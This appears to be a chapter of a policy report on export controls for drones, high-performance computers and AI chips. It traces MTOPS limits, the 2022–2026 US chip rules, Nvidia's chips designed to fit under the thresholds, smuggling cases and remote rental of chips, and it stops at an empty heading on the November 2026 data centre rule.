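The trade in ordinary parts was even harder to control. Both armies began to fly drones connected to long spools of fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. In August 2025 alone, China exported more than 500,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable to Russia and little more than 100 kilometres to Ukraine, according to Chinese customs data. Telephone and internet companies use the same cable, so it is unclear how much went to the war, but the figures suggest that sellers had little trouble supplying Russia.

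Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, complained in May 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine while continuing to supply Russia. China denied supplying weapons to either side. If Zelensky was right, China enforced its use-based rule against Ukraine but not Russia. The controls also made parts more expensive and slower to obtain, which pushed Ukrainian firms to make more of their own.

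### Western parts in the Shahed

Iran built the Shahed under sanctions, using electronics from the countries that had imposed them. Conflict Armament Research, a group that documents weapons in war zones, examined Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine in late 2022. It found parts from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories, with companies based in the United States accounting for 82 percent of the parts. Ukrainian intelligence officers removed 52 components from one Shahed-136 and traced 40 of them to 13 American companies, according to an assessment that CNN reported in January 2023.

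These counts are based on the brand on each part, so they don't show who sold it to Iran. Many of the parts were cheap chips for cars and household appliances. Manufacturers make these chips by the million and sell them through distributors, so a chip can pass through several owners before it ends up in a drone. Some of the parts were too ordinary to be on the control lists when the war began.

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan therefore drew up a shared list of priority goods, largely from what investigators had found in wreckage. By February 2024 it had 50 customs codes, with the most wanted microchips at the top. The method is unusual because it starts from what the enemy used rather than from a technical threshold. Banks and shippers can also check the codes easily, and a trader in Hong Kong or Turkey who suddenly starts importing microchips under one of them stands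 out, even when each chip is worth a few dollars.

The list appears to have reduced the value of Russia's imports modestly, but the quantity may have fallen more because prices rose. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth of battlefield goods between January and October 2023, about 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods going to Russia rose by 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, while prices for the same kinds of goods going elsewhere rose by 9 percent.

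At those prices, a Russian buyer with a fixed budget would get little more than half as many parts as in 2021. Some of the increase may reflect a shift to better or different products within each category, so the true premium could be smaller. The premium still works like a heavy tax on Russia's arms industry, but a chip that cost $10 before the war remains a trivial part of the price of an attack drone. The controls cost Russia money and caused delays, but they did not stop it from expanding production.

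### Gifts, home workshops and free software

Much of the drone supply in Ukraine came from volunteers and donors rather than through sales to an army. Ukrainian volunteers had bought drones for soldiers since 2014, and after the full-scale invasion charities such as Come Back Alive and the Serhiy Prytula Foundation used public donations to buy them in large numbers. In July 2022 the government started a fundraising campaign called the Army of Drones and asked people abroad to send drones they already owned. Russian volunteers also collected for their side.

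End-use controls mostly do not apply to retail gifts like these, because the shop has no military customer. In Ukraine's case, the European authorities did not want to stop the trade anyway.

Volunteers also built drones. An FPV (first-person view) drone, which a pilot steers through video goggles, started as a racing toy. It has a carbon-fibre frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small circuit board, and a version that can carry an explosive charge costs roughly $500 in parts. By 2024 Ukrainian volunteers were running free online courses, with government encouragement, for people who wanted to assemble the drones at home. Since no one exports a finished drone, a government has to control the parts, as China has with some of them. But the motors and batteries also suit electric skateboards and model aircraft.

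Hobbyists give away the software that runs on the circuit board. Betaflight, which many FPV drones use, keeps a fast aircraft stable. ArduPilot can also fly planned routes by itself. It began around 2007 as a project for model aircraft, and volunteers maintain it under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. The project asks its developers not to knowingly help people turn it into a weapon, but people who simply download the software are not bound by that request. US export rules mostly exempt software that anyone can get for free.

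On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in an attack on bombers at several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. It had hidden 117 small drones in wooden cabins on lorries, whose drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. Near the bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control. Operators steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, and ArduPilot kept each drone steady despite delays and gaps in the connection. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft; American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which around 10 were destroyed.

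The range limit was irrelevant to the attack, because lorries carried the drones most of the way and each drone had to fly only a few kilometres. A customs officer who inspected one would have found a quadcopter far below every missile threshold, running a program that students use for crop surveys.

### America's restriction on foreign drones

Since December 2025 the United States has restricted drones by where they were made. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most radio equipment before anyone can sell it there. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) put all foreign-made drones and critical parts on a list of equipment that cannot receive new approvals. The parts include flight controllers, radios, batteries and motors. The notice calls drones "inherently dual-use" and warns that foreign ones could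 spy on Americans or stop working after a hostile software update.

This restriction depends on where a drone is made, not on what it can do, how its owner uses it or who owns the factory. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it covers American companies that manufacture abroad, which rules naming particular firms can miss. For example, a ban naming only DJI could have missed the drone that Anzu Robotics, a Texas company, began selling in 2024, which was built in Malaysia to a design licensed from DJI.

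Naming firms has also led to litigation. The Pentagon lists DJI among companies that it says support China's military. In August 2026 a federal appeals court told a lower court to reconsider whether DJI belongs on that list (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). It found that the lower court had erred by relying only on the unclassified record.

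The restriction still allows shops to import and sell models that the FCC had already approved, and owners can keep flying the drones they have. According to Steptoe, existing models may receive software updates until at least January 2029. Within weeks, the FCC first exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those that meet a standard for American-made products. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended both exemptions to January 2028. It has also exempted toy drones, and by July 2026 it had listed conditional approvals for 15 companies. Foreign-made products keep these approvals only while the applicant follows its plan to move production to the United States.

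When Washington eased drone export controls in August 2026, its aim was partly industrial. President Trump imposed tariffs on imported drones and parts the same day, and Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) describes both measures as support for American manufacturers. Those manufacturers start far behind foreign producers. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy some 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Vladimir Putin said that Russia's forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Most were small, short-range aircraft that the 1987 limits would not have covered, and both countries built them largely from Chinese parts.

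## Computer and AI chips from 1990 to 2025: performance limits and products built to fit them

The 1987 missile limits stayed the same while drones changed, but the United States kept raising its performance limit for computers, from 195 million operations a second in 1992 to 190 billion in 2002, because ordinary machines kept exceeding it. In 2022 it set performance limits for individual AI chips, and Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, designed products to fit just under each new limit.

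### The MTOPS limits

Engineers use fast computers to design submarines and nuclear weapons, and forecasters use the same machines to predict the weather. The United States rated them in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and required export licences above a certain rating. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, describe four tiers:

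| Tier | Countries | Licence required in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia and others | None |
| 2 | Much of Latin America, Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and 45 others | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons users, above 7,000 for anyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For practically everything, with refusal expected |

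The third tier combined a technology-based restriction with a use-based one. Between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, a sale needed a licence only if the buyer was military or worked on weapons, and it was up to the seller to find out. Sellers soon misjudged buyers, or buyers deceived them. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, after the US government had refused several licences for nuclear-related sales. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army. The Sun machine went back to the United States that November. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the IBM computers to a commercial centre in the same city.

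In November 1997 Congress ordered exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they shipped any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the agencies reviewed 938 notifications in the first 13 months and objected to 101. They eventually approved 16 of the 101, refused 6, and returned the other 79 applications undecided, which in effect blocked those sales. Some exporters then dropped the original sale and sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence.

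### One check in China

The 1997 law also required the Commerce Department to check every such computer after shipment. In the first year, American companies exported 390 of them to tier 3 countries, and GAO found that officials had completed checks on 104, or 27 percent. Officials had checked one of the 191 computers sent to China.

Of the other 190, 105 shipped before June 1998, when China first agreed to any checks. Another 82 shipped later but without a Chinese end-user certificate, which the agreement required but American rules did not yet oblige exporters to obtain. The agreement gave inspectors little power. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told the Senate that China treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that one of its own ministries do the checking. American officials could attend only by invitation, and China allowed no checks more than six months after a computer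 arrived.

All 104 completed checks were favourable, but a favourable result meant only that an officer had seen the computer and noticed nothing suspicious. One unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Johnson pointed out that a visit could show where a computer was but not what it was doing. Experts would have had to examine the machine's internal data to verify its use, and this would have been expensive and intrusive. By January 2002 the backlog had grown to about 700 checks, some of them on computers that were no longer fast enough to be worth controlling.

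### Raising the limit

The limits for tier 3 rose five times in six years:

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government set these figures by asking what computer companies expected to sell next. In August 2000 manufacturers forecast that an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available within months, so the government set the new limit at 28,000 MTOPS. Officials considered it hopeless to control machines built from processors that were made in the tens of thousands each month. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits many would have needed a licence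 for export to any buyer in China.

The government conceded that computers in the newly freed range had important military uses. American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's report to Congress in August listed only 22 of the 172 known military uses below the new limit, and contained no explanation of how any of them would affect American security.

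The limits may not have had to rise so quickly. Fast computers came mostly from American firms and their subsidiaries, whereas foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products by the late 1990s. GAO's *Export Controls* concluded in 1998 that tier 3 countries had no unrestricted foreign source of machines above 2,000 MTOPS. The limits therefore still gave the US government some control over individual machines when it began to relax them.

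Clusters were a harder problem. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers connected by a network, with software that divides a calculation among them. By May 1999 people had used parts that anyone could buy to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit set the following year. The software needed to run them was free on the internet. An Indian research centre on the US list of dangerous buyers advertised that it had developed its own clusters.

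A cluster could not fully replace a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. Some calculations also need the processors to exchange data faster than an ordinary network allows. Even so, GAO titled its report "System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective", and none of the alternative measures under study solved the problem. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure that was better suited to newer processors but still could not account for computers that a buyer purchased separately and connected later.

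### October 2022: computing power and connections

AI developers train their largest models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia in California and made by TSMC in Taiwan. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* restricted sales of the fastest of these chips to China, along with some of the equipment for making them. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so it applied to TSMC's factories.

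The rule included end-use controls on supercomputers, but it relied mainly on a performance limit. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that the policy had made it much harder for exporters to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes.

A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two numbers. The first was a score of 4,800 for computing power, which the Bureau later tidied up and named total processing performance (TPP):

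TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It can do twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. (Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations.)

The second number was the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* gives the limit as 600 gigabytes a second. This criterion directly addressed clusters, because chips that train a model together must constantly pass results to one another and sit idle much of the time if the connections are slow.

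A chip below either limit was exempt. In November 2022, a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In the spring of 2023 it added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the connection speed cut from 900 to 400. The H800's TPP was about 15,800, more than three times the TPP limit, but its slower connection made it legal to sell.

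Slower connections reduce performance, though engineers can limit the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes dedicating 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication and limiting how many groups of chips the model used for each word or part of a word. Giving up 15 percent of the processing units is a significant loss, but a chip just under the 4,800 limit would have been far slower.

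### October 2023: performance density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some legal chips were nearly as good for training AI as the forbidden ones. Its new rule dropped the connection test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed permission for sale to China if it met any of these four tests:

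| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |

The density test was meant to stop manufacturers from dividing one powerful chip into several smaller ones. If Nvidia made a chip a quarter the size of the H100, its TPP would be about 3,960, well under 4,800. Its density would still be 19.4, the same as the full chip's, so the new rule would cover it. Lowering the density requires more silicon for the same performance, which is expensive.

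The Bureau exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, mainly to avoid restricting computer gaming. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card scored 5,285, too high for the exemption, so the company made a slightly slower RTX 4090D for China. Some Chinese workshops were already rebuilding gaming cards for AI work. Nvidia's software prevents these cards from exchanging data directly. In 2024 the American start-up Tiny Corp published an altered driver that let 4090s do so, much as Fortify had unlocked the strong encryption in Netscape's browser.

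### The H20

Within weeks of the 2023 rule, the press was reporting that Nvidia had a new chip for China, the H20. It uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, 814 square millimetres in area, with much of its computing power switched off. Nvidia rates it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

- TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368
- Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below 2,400. At 2,400, it would have met the third test, because its density is high enough. The H20 exceeds the fourth test's TPP threshold of 1,600, but its density is 9 percent below the required 3.2. So Nvidia did not even have to notify the government before selling it. The table compares the H20 with the earlier chips, using Nvidia's published figures.

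| Chip | TPP | Density | Connection (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Restricted in 2022? | Restricted in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |

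The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, but its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, is higher because the 2023 rule did not limit it. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's usual 80. Because the rule dropped the test for connection speed between chips, Nvidia could restore the full 900 gigabytes a second.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a trained model is answering questions. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read through the model's weights. If a single H20 runs a model with 70 billion one-byte weights for one user, reading those 70 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two operations per weight, takes less than half a millisecond, so the computing power that Nvidia removed would hardly have helped.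 In this example, the H20 can generate at most 57 tokens a second, and the H100 at most 48.

The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. In this example, the H20 spends as long on arithmetic as on reading at about 37 users, while the H100 reaches that point at nearly 300. Memory speed matters more again in long conversations, because the chip must also reread stored data about the earlier text. Training is mostly limited by arithmetic, so the H20 is much worse at it than the H100.

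In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around her limits so that China could use it for AI, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia's H20 stayed legal for another 16 months, and analysts expected the company to sell more than a million in China in 2024. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, or any chip that matched its memory or connection bandwidth, but officials allowed sales again that summer.

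### Stockpiles

Chinese buyers could also legally buy as much as possible before a rule took effect. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules to prepare, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment.

Short notice of a rule limited stockpiling only when the rule came as a surprise. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new restrictions. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year. The October rule came before the remaining $4 billion worth was due. A year later, Chinese companies were buying up high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, from Samsung before the United States restricted it in December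 2024.

A stockpile gives a company time, but it becomes less useful as newer chips come out. An A800 bought in 2023 had the same computing power in 2025, but by then American companies were buying chips that were several times faster.

### Chips made for someone else

Chinese companies design AI chips too, and some needed TSMC to make them. A foundry such as TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, so it has to work out whether a design exceeds the limits and who the chip is really for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that this was difficult because contracts could forbid a foundry to study a customer's design file, and even an expert may struggle to tell from the file how fast a chip will be.

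Since October 2023 the Bureau had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with fast memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. It later concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion and have another company package it into a more powerful product that the foundry would never see.

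The best-known case involved Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for it since 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had supplied chips of a matching design to Sophgo, a Chinese company with links to bitcoin mining. TSMC stopped the shipments to Sophgo and told the American government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

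By then, more than two million chips had already left the factory, according to government officials cited by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two such chips, so this would be enough for about a million processors, before losses in assembly. If the figure is right, one disguised customer obtained more AI chips than Huawei could probably have had made in China over the same period.

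In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded by requiring foundries to presume that a chip made with an advanced process was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The restriction on chip performance now depended heavily on who the customer was. Foundries could accept performance statements from 33 approved chip designers, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. For other customers, the Bureau relied partly on a transistor count by the foundry or one of 24 approved packaging companies. Foundries also had to send the Bureau reports on certain designers not yet approved.

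### Whack-a-Chip

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that limits on hardware are futile because better software lets Chinese companies train good models on weaker chips. They examined the code and documents that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had released with several of its models, and tried to work out which chips it had used. They did not run experiments or train models themselves.

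Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. They narrowed down the possible chips in three steps:

1. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which ruled out AMD, the other main supplier.
2. It used a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since the A100's generation, which ruled out older ones.
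3. It let chips read each other's memory directly across a network, which Nvidia allows only on data-centre chips, so the gaming cards were out.

That left the A100, the H100, the H20 and a few others, and nothing in the code distinguished them. The evidence for the H20 is Tencent's statement in the project's documentation. A company with smuggled chips would have reason to name a legal one instead, but Tencent had openly named the restricted A100 in another model's documentation, which makes a cover-up less likely.

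Gupta and colleagues also present that model, and a video-game project that used eight H100s, as evidence that Tencent had got round the controls. This evidence is weaker, because Tencent could have bought A100s legally before October 2022, and eight H100s fit in a single server, which a company can rent abroad.

If Tencent's statement is true, the study shows that a Chinese company could train a competitive model on chips that the rules allowed. Hunyuan-Large did well on standard tests against open-weight models from Meta, the French company Mistral and DeepSeek. The study does not report how many H20s Tencent used or for how long, and it includes no matching training run on H100s, so it can't show how much the limits hindered Tencent.

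Training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on 5,000 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed would take roughly 12 weeks with H20s and less than two with H100s. This estimate assumes that training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of text. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights at a time and was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, for a total of roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

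The software techniques in the study are real improvements. Tencent used a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token, and split the model across many chips in a way that reduced waiting. Better software helps China reach any given level of ability sooner and makes a fixed hardware limit less effective over time. But American companies use the same techniques on faster chips, so better software does not by itself close the gap between a company with H20s and one with H100s.

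### What the limits cost China

A Chinese company needs about seven H20s to get the computing power that an American company gets from one H100. If an H20 costs half as much as an H100, the Chinese company pays more than three times as much for the same computing power, not counting electricity and extra buildings. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

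China's own production had not filled the gap. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the total computing power of the AI chips that Huawei and Nvidia were expected to make. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, McGuire estimated Huawei's total at about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. He expected Huawei to make more chips each year, but Nvidia's production and the speed of its chips were growing faster.

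These figures overstate the difference between the two countries' AI industries, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies also use stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips. The performance limits are also only partly responsible for the difference. Huawei's factories fall short largely because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips. Without those restrictions, a limit on Nvidia's exports might have done little more than lead Chinese buyers to switch to Huawei.

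Critics such as Lewis see this as the long-term danger. Lewis's *H200* argues that the MTOPS limits encouraged China to build its own chip industry and that the AI limits will do the same. China was already spending heavily on chips before October 2022, so some of the industry's growth would have happened anyway. But the AI limits gave Chinese internet companies, which had mostly preferred Nvidia, a strong reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve.

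## AI chips from 2023 to 2026: smuggling, remote rental and new rules on use

Under the performance limits, Chinese companies that wanted to use chips much faster than the H20 had to buy them from smugglers or rent them in another country. Smuggling broke American law, but renting usually did not until November 2026, when the United States began to restrict which customers foreign data centres may serve with American chips.

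### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites "one estimate", without naming its source, of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. That is about as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

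Feldgoise explains how researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and counting the chips in those schemes gives a minimum. Epoch AI, a research group, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have then used statistical models to estimate how many chips were smuggled undetected. The total depends heavily on that estimate. It is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is still hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90 percent is.

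In June 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The 450,000 figure averages 225,000 a year, which is within that range but well above the median. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has a higher estimate. It says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run around a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. That total may cover a longer period.

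### A route through Houston

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court records, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Investigators traced more than $50 million of Hao Global's funding to China.

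Prosecutors allege the rest of the route in criminal complaints against two other businessmen. They say straw buyers told sellers the chips were for customers in America, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently an invented company. The export papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

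At about $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy some 5,000 chips, or roughly 1 percent of the 450,000. Other alleged schemes were much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, but not the company itself. They allege that a Southeast Asian firm bought about $2.5 billion of servers, that many of these went on to China, and that the defendants set out dummy servers for inspectors to see. If that is true, a post-shipment check can fail even when an officer visits and counts the machines.

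### Megaspeed

The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect it of passing chips on to China. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) sets out the timeline, partly from New York Times reporting.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they operated. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese internet company Alibaba,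 raised billions of dollars and bought chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean.

Whether anyone broke the law depends on whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company and whether chips were sent into China. If Megaspeed was a Chinese company using a Singapore front, the shipments needed licences from the start. If it was the Singapore company it appeared to be, the offence would be sending chips into China, since renting them to Alibaba from Southeast Asia was legal at the time. Investigators had settled neither question by early December 2026.

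Nvidia may have had reason to suspect Megaspeed, since a new firm with little cash that wants billions of dollars' worth of chips is somewhat like the bakery ordering lasers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance. But Alibaba's commitment gave Nvidia a plausible and lawful explanation for the order. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from Nvidia's other customers.

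One of these may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. McGuire notes that companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because the export rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He thought he had become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. When senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, he did not give a number.

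In his written response to the accusations, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. He said he did not believe Megaspeed was sending chips to China, and that Nvidia was investigating the recent reports. He also denied giving confidential information to Alice Huang, with whom he had had an undisclosed relationship. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the company, accused him in her opening statement of having repeatedly lied to the public and investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No court has ruled on her accusation.

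### Renting instead of buying

Export rules apply when goods, software or technology cross a border or change hands abroad. An engineer in Shenzhen can run a program on a computer in Malaysia and get the results without receiving the computer itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

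Both opinions predate the AI chip limits by years. Under them, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia after October 2023 could still rent the same H100s, in the same building, from a Malaysian owner. BIS made a narrow exception in May 2025, when it warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

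In March 2023, five months after the first AI chip rule, the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI firms were using cloud providers and rental deals to access restricted chips. Two years later, the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 servers that their employer had rented there, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home.

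The deals became much larger. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured most of about 15,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Osaka through a Japanese company, Datasection. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, an American agency began to map how Chinese firms rented chips legally.

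By early November 2026 Nvidia was imposing its own limits. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company had set its cloud partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

In January 2026, however, the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on direct sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

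The rule still starts from a technology limit. A chip qualifies for this review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. Its TPP is nearly ten times the lowest threshold in the 2023 rule. The H200 uses the same silicon as the H100 but has more and faster memory, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The Blackwell chips are over the new limit.

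The exporter then has to meet conditions on the sale and use of the chips, most of which appear in the Federal Register:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
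- The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the sale must not break existing controls on military and other forbidden users.

American officials can check some of these conditions from within the United States. Nvidia's sales records show whether it has kept to the cap. For example, if it had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, it could send 400,000 to China and Macau. The laboratory can confirm that a crate contains H200s and nothing faster. Neither check shows who uses the chips later, so the United States relies mainly on the Chinese recipient to police its own users. American officers can visit sites in China only with the Chinese government's consent.

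In late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. Nvidia had earned no revenue from them yet and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Chinese officials had reason to keep them out because China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales would help Chinese firms train advanced models in the short term but did not appear to change China's drive for its own technology. If they are right, the policy gives up some of the American advantage without achieving its stated long-term aim of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American designs.

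### The data centre rule of November 2026

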